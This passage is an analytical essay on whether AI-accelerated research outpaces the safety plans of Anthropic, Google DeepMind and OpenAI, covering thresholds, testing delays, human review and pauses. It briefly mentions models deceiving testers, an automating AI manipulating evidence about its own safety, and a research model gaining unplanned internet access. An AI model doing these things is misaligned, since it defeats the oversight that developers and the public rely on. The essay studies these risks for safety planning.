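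In Greenblatt's formula, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI raises research labor fourfold, and each extra chip costs the same however many the company uses. The added labor makes each extra chip more useful, so the company should add research compute until the benefit of one more chip falls back to its original level, which happens when compute has also risen fourfold. The extra labor makes progress 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. The extra compute multiplies this by 4^0.45, or about 1.9, so progress becomes four times as fast overall.

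Going by the exponents, labor accounts for 55 percent of the acceleration and compute for 45 percent. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, gives the result as 44 percent for AI, 36 percent for research compute and 20 percent unexplained.

This argument is about what a sensible company would do, and doesn't show what Anthropic did. There is some evidence that Anthropic could have done the same. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year, which would help pay for the chips. One employee told METR that researchers were now limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code. But Anthropic's compute was also growing quickly while progress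 was slower, before October 2025, so only growth above the old rate can explain an acceleration. Total spending also doesn't show how much of the new compute went to research.

The assumption that chips have a constant cost is probably false, as Tadepalli acknowledges. To give research more chips, Anthropic has to buy them or take them from training and serving customers, and each addition may cost more than the last. If the cost of an extra chip doubles whenever research compute doubles, four times the labor justifies only about 1.6 times the compute, and labor's share of the credit rises from 55 to 77 percent. It reaches 80 percent if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. If labor and compute are harder to substitute for each other than Greenblatt's formula assumes, labor's share stays below 75 percent even when the cost rises fourfold.

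Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips into research. Labor would get 80 percent of the credit only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if that were true, because leading AI companies constantly reconsider how to use their chips.

A much larger weight for labor, such as 0.9, would also support METR's attribution. But AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests a smaller weight. If labor's weight were one-third, AI would account for only about 27 percent of the acceleration and research compute for about 53 percent.

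This disagreement is partly about what to count as caused by AI. In Tadepalli's account, Anthropic adds research compute because AI has made it worth adding. Without AI, Anthropic would have had neither the extra labor nor the extra compute, so METR could reasonably attribute both to AI. But the split between labor and compute matters a great deal for predicting what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, because only labor's contribution could then increase. Tadepalli concludes that the findings favor regulation that limits research compute. If the split is right, much of the measured acceleration is also not evidence that software progress could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

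Tadepalli's argument also implies a much smaller labor uplift than Cotra's. Under Greenblatt's formula, tripling the speed of software progress takes 7.4 times the labor if research compute stays on its old trend. If the company raises compute in proportion to labor, it takes only 3 times the labor, without accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. This lower figure is close to the 2.5 that Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code in July and far below the 12 that staff reported in October.

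METR said it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next year. Tadepalli accepts this but attributes it to Anthropic's ability to keep adding research compute, so the statement doesn't settle whether compute could limit AI research.

### What the agents can do

OpenAI's September post on research acceleration showed steep growth in the use of agents but gave no figure for the overall speedup. Heavy use doesn't translate directly into labor uplift, because people have to check the agents' work and redo whatever the agents get wrong. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten tasks that would each take the researcher three hours, and needs half an hour to check each result. If the agent succeeds at 25 percent of such tasks, it saves 7.5 hours on average, but checking takes 5, so the researcher finishes only about 1.1 times as fast. At 50 percent, it saves 15 hours, checking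 still takes 5, and the researcher finishes 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the success rate in this example raises the net saving from 2.5 hours to 10, which is one way that steady improvement in AI could produce a fairly sudden rise in uplift.

A company that tracked its agents' success rate could still misread it, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at, the success rate rises even if the agents haven't improved. If they start giving agents harder tasks, the rate understates the agents' improvement.

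Anthropic has proposed a more direct measure of AI's contribution to its research, the share of tasks at different levels of automation. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of this measure, alongside measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its compute. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

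Such an extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones. Developers usually automate the easier tasks first, so the last few percent could take much longer. Anthropic's figures on compute could eventually be more informative about bottlenecks than its figures on automation. If the company regularly published how much research compute it uses, outsiders could check whether that amount had grown in proportion to AI labor, as Tadepalli supposes.

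METR also tests public models, so outsiders can compare its results with the companies' own reports. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time the task takes a person. That length had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

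The models did worse at tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, which is part of its own staff's job, and the staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

These failures fit METR's caution that the doubling at Anthropic applies to well-specified tasks. But the result for test design is hard to interpret, because a score of zero can't show whether models are getting closer to success. Until recently, agents also failed at most of the engineering work they now do well.

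### Measurements against forecasts

Some well-informed forecasters expected a much smaller acceleration in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, and that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. In the spring, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that a fourfold labor uplift at Anthropic was very unlikely.

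How far off Greenblatt's forecast was depends on which measurement is right. If overall progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8), the figure Lifland and colleagues use. With Tadepalli's figure of 44 percent for AI's share, the result is about 1.4 (2^0.44), just above the forecast. If overall progress was instead 1.4 times as fast, as METR estimates for models from all developers, and AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, the result is about 1.3 (1.4^0.8), at the top of Greenblatt's range.

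The forecast also implies a labor uplift of about 1.6 to 2.4 under Greenblatt's own formula, if software provides half of the growth in effective compute. Kwa's July estimate of 2.5 is only slightly higher. So the evidence from code suggests a small error, while the evidence from benchmark scores suggests a large one. Some of the difference could be real, because Anthropic's models improved in the three months between the two measurements. Kwa also left out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

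Anthropic's own estimates rose during the year. In April, the company said it was well short of doubling its pace. In August, it reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In late September, according to Mowshowitz, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

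These figures were close enough to two that a small error could determine whether Anthropic had reached a limit in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

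## Whether company safety plans depend on gradual progress

AI companies test new models, study how they fail and fix their safeguards before building more dangerous models. This takes time, so a safety plan that works at today's pace could fail if progress sped up. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have published plans that account for faster progress, but parts of each plan work only if people have enough time.

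### Google DeepMind's continuity premise

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan relies on what they call approximate continuity. Roughly, they expect no "large discontinuous jumps in general AI capabilities" as long as inputs such as compute and research effort increase relatively gradually. Their example of such a jump is a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They think a company that took such a step would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

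If progress is continuous, DeepMind can test its safety methods on each generation of models and find mistaken assumptions as capabilities grow. It can also prepare for the next several increases in scale and leave research on much more powerful systems, including superintelligence, for later.

The premise does not limit how much capabilities can improve in a given month or year, because Shah and colleagues find it plausible that automated research will start a runaway feedback loop.

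Suppose DeepMind tests a model after every doubling of effective compute. Each doubling adds about 4.5 ECI points, so each test covers the same small step in capability. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a doubling took just under four months. At ten times that pace, a doubling takes 12 days. Progress is equally continuous at either pace, but at the faster one the testers have 12 days to find out what is wrong with one model before the next arrives.

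The premise also implies gradual progress only if the inputs increase gradually. Full automation might multiply research effort hundreds of times within a few months, as in Forethought's 900-fold scenario. A large jump in capabilities would then be consistent with the premise, but DeepMind would lose the chance to learn from the intermediate steps. Companies have so far automated research piece by piece, which makes such a surge less likely, though automating the last few pieces could have the largest effect.

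A single discovery could also cause a jump, even if chips were scarce. If a new algorithm suddenly made training ten times as efficient, effective compute would double 3.3 times at once. That would add about 15 ECI points, or slightly more than a year of progress at the historical pace. Bottlenecks therefore can't guarantee that progress stays gradual. Shah and colleagues assume it will because AI progress has not looked so discontinuous. That is good evidence about a period when people did most of the research, but it may not apply once AI does most of it.

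DeepMind accepts that an acceleration would leave very little time to notice and react to problems. It plans to have AI do more of the safety work, and it prefers safeguards that developers can quickly add to existing training methods. Its plan therefore depends less on slow progress than on AI being able to speed up safety work enough to keep pace.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic tries to detect acceleration and respond to it. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 sets a threshold for automated AI research. The company reaches this threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically.

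Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. The company compares the new rate both with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

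Anthropic gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling of effective compute, the model gains about 29 points instead of 14. If training compute still triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years of normal software progress. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

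Anthropic has found the threshold hard to define. In February it described it as compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. This could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers, and in April the company clarified that it meant faster progress. The July revision addressed a harder case, in which AI greatly speeds up research while something else slows it down.

Suppose progress would have slowed from 14 ECI points a year to 7 because new ideas were getting harder to find, but help from AI keeps it at 14. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that the trend might continue if the other factors kept offsetting AI's contribution.

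This reasoning depends on a bottleneck in which ideas get harder to find just fast enough to offset AI's growing contribution. If AI's contribution grew faster than that, progress would accelerate, and by the time progress reached 28 points a year, AI would be making it four times as fast as it would otherwise be. The acceleration would still trigger the threshold, but by then AI would be contributing far more than a twofold speedup suggests. Anthropic could get an earlier warning by tracking AI's contribution separately, though METR's work at the company showed how hard that contribution is to estimate.

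Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, to examine its models for dangerous behavior, and to pursue ambitious security projects. If the public version of a risk report leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions, Anthropic must also get an outside review of the report. Anthropic recommends that every developer at this level make a strong argument that its models are secure from theft and have not acquired dangerous goals, but it does not promise to meet that standard itself regardless of what competitors do.

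### The August Risk Report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the models the company had in July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to its production software. But the company did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, so it placed itself below the threshold.

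This argument assumes that heavy use of AI has so far accelerated research much less than the amount of use might suggest, as the bottleneck arguments would predict. It does not assume that the bottlenecks will last, because Anthropic repeats the assessment every three to six months.

In November, METR judged that the July models posed little risk but might already have crossed the threshold. These judgments are consistent because METR regards the threshold as an early warning. Models should reach such a threshold while they are still fairly safe, so that the company has time to prepare for more dangerous ones.

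The disagreement about the threshold was over a very small difference. From a starting rate of 14 ECI points a year, the 1.97-fold acceleration that METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators would give 27.6 points a year, and a full doubling would give 28. Nobody can measure progress that precisely, so a plan that treats the two differently needs to account for uncertainty.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected in its May review that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. An argument that a model is safe because it can't do all of a researcher's job works only if the remaining human work keeps research slow. Under a simplified calculation that gives labor and compute equal weight, AI could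 make overall progress almost three times as fast even if people still had to do 5 percent of the work.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the February report if it had relied only on the report's own evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. Waiting to see what a model can do is a reasonable way to check a safety claim when models improve slowly, but it offers little protection if the company has built a far more capable model by the time the evidence arrives.

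In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing for a public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra thinks METR's assessment shows that the company has already met it. The policy's wording gives this reading some support, because Anthropic only has to expect a doubling and find it plausible that AI is substantially responsible. METR's best guess would satisfy both conditions.

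However, METR may have compared recent progress with a slow period, while the policy compares it with the fastest extended period of progress made without much help from AI. The low end of METR's range for the acceleration is also well below a doubling. The public evidence therefore doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it does justify preparing as if it had.

### OpenAI's higher threshold

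The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. The early sign of this is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The later sign is that a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth as long as in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months.

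OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. Those safeguards matter for automated research because a model can help build its successor without being released.

OpenAI (May 2026) said the framework was still the foundation of how it manages its most serious risks. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it now requires safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. These additions strengthen the checks on a model but do not by themselves define dangerous self-improvement.

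A fivefold acceleration is much harder to reach than Anthropic's twofold threshold. By the same simplified arithmetic, making overall progress five times as fast requires software progress to be nine times as fast, which takes an 81-fold labor uplift, compared with a ninefold uplift for Anthropic's threshold.

OpenAI's later sign, an acceleration that lasts several months, would also appear very late. At five times the historical pace, models gain about 17 ECI points in three months, more than the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. By the time OpenAI was sure the acceleration had lasted that long, its models would have gone from barely helping its researchers to something like doing much of their work, or would have improved by an equally large amount beyond that point.

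A bottleneck could also prevent the later sign from ever appearing. If scarce compute capped progress at three times its old speed, AI could do all of OpenAI's research without making progress five times as fast. OpenAI would then have to recognize the danger from the early sign, a superhuman research scientist. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework has no clear test for this sign and does not define which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. It also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category for which GPT-5.5's documentation listed no outside evaluators. Outside evaluators could help most with this category because OpenAI has a strong commercial interest in continuing its research.

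OpenAI has shown that it can act on uncertain evidence about another danger, cyberattacks. It rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cyberattack capabilities, then announced that it could no longer rule out the Critical level. A company that acts once it can no longer show a model is safe would keep up with rapid progress more easily than one that waits for proof of danger.

### Testing before deployment

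The faster progress is, the more AI models improve while a company carries out its safety work. This table shows how many ECI points the leading models would gain during several steps of that work, starting from the historical pace of 14 points a year.

| Step | Historical pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research | 0.5 | 1.1 | 5.4 |
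| The 30 days Anthropic gives outside reviewers to comment | 1.2 | 2.3 | 12 |
| A three-month evaluation | 3.5 | 7 | 35 |
| The longest planned gap between Anthropic's risk reports, six months | 7 | 14 | 70 |

A three-month evaluation can still show whether the tested model is safe, however fast the rest of the field moves, but there is a problem if the company starts using newer models before the evaluation ends. At ten times the historical pace, those models would be up to 35 points ahead, more than twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Testing before public release would also be too late if a model had already spent three months helping to design its successors.

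METR's review, for example, appeared on November 5 but covered the models that Anthropic had on July 15, almost four months earlier. If Anthropic was progressing at twice the historical pace, its best models could have improved by about 9 points in the meantime. Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. This shortens the gap if the company recognizes the danger promptly.

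In 2024, Anthropic's policy required a round of tests every three months. This schedule was already tight, and Anthropic finished one round three days late. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The revised policy also called for a full assessment sooner if effective compute grew fourfold.

A testing trigger based on effective compute adapts to acceleration better than one based on the calendar. Fourfold growth in effective compute adds about 9 ECI points, which takes almost eight months at the historical pace and 23 days at ten times that pace. The company would still test each model before capabilities had advanced too far, but at the faster pace it would have to finish its tests within 23 days or stop and wait for them. Progress would then be both continuous and fast, which DeepMind's premise allows for.

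Better models also take longer to test. Kinniment and colleagues at METR report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Suppose testers time a person doing each task, and the hardest tasks a model can complete take a person 40 hours. If that length doubles every four months, the hardest tasks will take 320 hours, or eight working weeks, a year later. If it doubles every two months, they will take 2,560 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Testers could divide the tasks among several people or estimate the times, but the results would be less reliable.

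### Learning from weaker models

Safety researchers often assume that problems will show up in weaker models before they become catastrophic. This is why DeepMind wants progress to be continuous, and Anthropic relies on a similar idea. Anthropic claims in its August report that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. (A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions.) The company lists as one limitation of this argument that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

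A bottleneck that slows the average pace of progress would not remove this limitation. Even if progress took years, a small step could give a model the ability to deceive its testers. Conversely, lessons from one model may carry over to the next even if only a few weeks separate them. Researchers need each model to resemble the last in the relevant ways, and they need enough time to study it.

Companies can make the steps smaller by training new models more often, but this leaves less time to study each one. At ten times the historical pace, a company that limited every step to one ECI point, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, would have a new model every two and a half days. Researchers could hardly study each one carefully, though AI might be able to compare them automatically. Larger steps leave more time for study, but they widen the gap in ability between the older model and the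 newer one it supervises, which Shah and colleagues expect to make supervision harder.

### Time to repair safeguards

Companies also need time to build safeguards before a model becomes dangerous enough to need them. DeepMind plans to forecast when its models will reach a dangerous level and prepare on that schedule. Suppose a security upgrade takes six months, and the company starts when its best model is 7 ECI points below the level that requires the upgrade. At the historical pace, the upgrade is ready just in time. At twice that pace, the company's models reach that level in three months, three months before the upgrade is ready. At ten times the historical pace, they reach it in 18 days.

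The company could start earlier, but to allow for a tenfold acceleration it would have to begin 70 points ahead, when it might not know what kind of safeguard it would need. A temporary acceleration would cause the same problem, because the company would need the safeguard during the acceleration.

Some repairs are much quicker. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Automated safeguards like this can keep working however fast models improve, as long as more capable models can't get around them. Other repairs take longer because they require new hardware, staff or research. Anthropic recommends security strong enough to resist very well-resourced attackers once AI can automate research, and a company can't put that in place in a few weeks unless it has already done most of the work.

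### Human review

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy must approve each risk report and decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Its board and a separate trust also receive the report, and at least 200 employees can read it unredacted. These people can work faster in an emergency, but if AI research became ten times as fast, they couldn't speed up by the same amount.

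AI can help with the analysis, as DeepMind proposes. Suppose an evaluation takes 90 days, of which 18 require human judgment. If AI does the rest ten times as fast as people would, the evaluation takes about 25 days. At ten times the historical pace of progress, models would gain almost 10 ECI points in that time, compared with 35 if people did all the work. Even if the AI worked instantly, models would gain about 7 points during the 18 days of human judgment, twice what they would gain during a full 90-day evaluation at the historical pace.

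Amdahl's law applies to safety work too. Human judgment that AI can't replace slows capabilities research, which gives safety researchers more time, but it also slows safety research, which makes that work fall further behind. A company could also face strong incentives to automate the judgment used in capabilities research sooner, because it makes money from more capable models.

Removing people from safety reviews is also risky. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI can automate research, it may produce much of the evidence about its own safety and be able to manipulate that evidence. The company therefore calls for very high standards of proof at that stage. The August report includes Claude's review of the report's main misalignment argument. Such a review could catch mistakes that people miss, but a model's review can't be decisive evidence that similar models are trustworthy.

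### Slowing down on purpose

Companies do not have to rely on natural bottlenecks to keep progress gradual, because they can choose to slow down. If a company refuses to train or use a more capable model until it has finished testing the last one, its safety plan could still work even if the bottleneck arguments are wrong.

OpenAI's actions in 2026 show that a leading company can pause training. On August 18, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had to make its training environments more secure before resuming or soon after, and its frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI also says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

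These pauses were short, and the September pause responded to a specific incident. Stopping for eleven days to fix a known problem is much easier than stopping for six months because models are improving faster than anyone can study them. Still, OpenAI stayed at the frontier despite the pauses. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the model had one of the two highest ECI scores.

Anthropic's 14-day wait, part of Amodei's proposal for pacing the frontier, would slow progress by a larger proportion if research accelerated. Suppose each new model takes 90 days to develop, and development can't begin until the company may use the previous model for research. Adding 14 days makes progress about 13 percent slower. If AI cuts development to 10 days, the same wait makes each generation take 24 days, so progress is less than half as fast as without it. However fast research became, the wait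 would limit Anthropic to 26 generations a year.

The wait would then act like the part of a project that can't be sped up in Amdahl's law. But researchers could keep working with the previous model for those 14 days, so the slowdown would be smaller than the law implies. Twenty-six generations a year could also produce enormous progress if each was much better than the last. Häggström is right that 14 days is too short to slow research much at present, but a longer wait could slow it greatly just when progress was fastest.

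Competition makes such pauses hard to sustain. If a company pauses for two weeks while a rival continues at the historical pace, the rival gains about half an ECI point, or more than five at ten times that pace. Faster progress makes a pause more useful for safety, but it also increases how far the pausing company falls behind.

Anthropic has already changed its policy because of this pressure. Semafor reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal account of the change, notes that the company had always been able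 to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

The July policy still commits Anthropic to delaying development in some circumstances. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them.

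Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when natural bottlenecks would be most valuable. Anthropic and OpenAI are both near the top of the ECI, so Anthropic would struggle to show a clear lead. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but outsiders can't count on it to do so. It argues for flexibility on the grounds that if careful developers stopped, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace. That concern is reasonable, but every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

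Rules that applied to all the companies would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. Anthropic has written that an effective way to slow AI development would "likely be a good thing", in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, and Amodei has since asked for legal limits on its speed. A limit on the speed of progress itself would be hard to enforce, because METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and was still very unsure how much progress had accelerated.

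Regulators could more easily measure and limit the computing power that companies use for research, which is the approach Tadepalli favors. This limit would keep research slow only if the bottleneck arguments are right that AI labor is a poor substitute for computing power. Otherwise, regulators would also have to limit how many AI researchers a company could run, or how soon it could use a new model to develop the next one.
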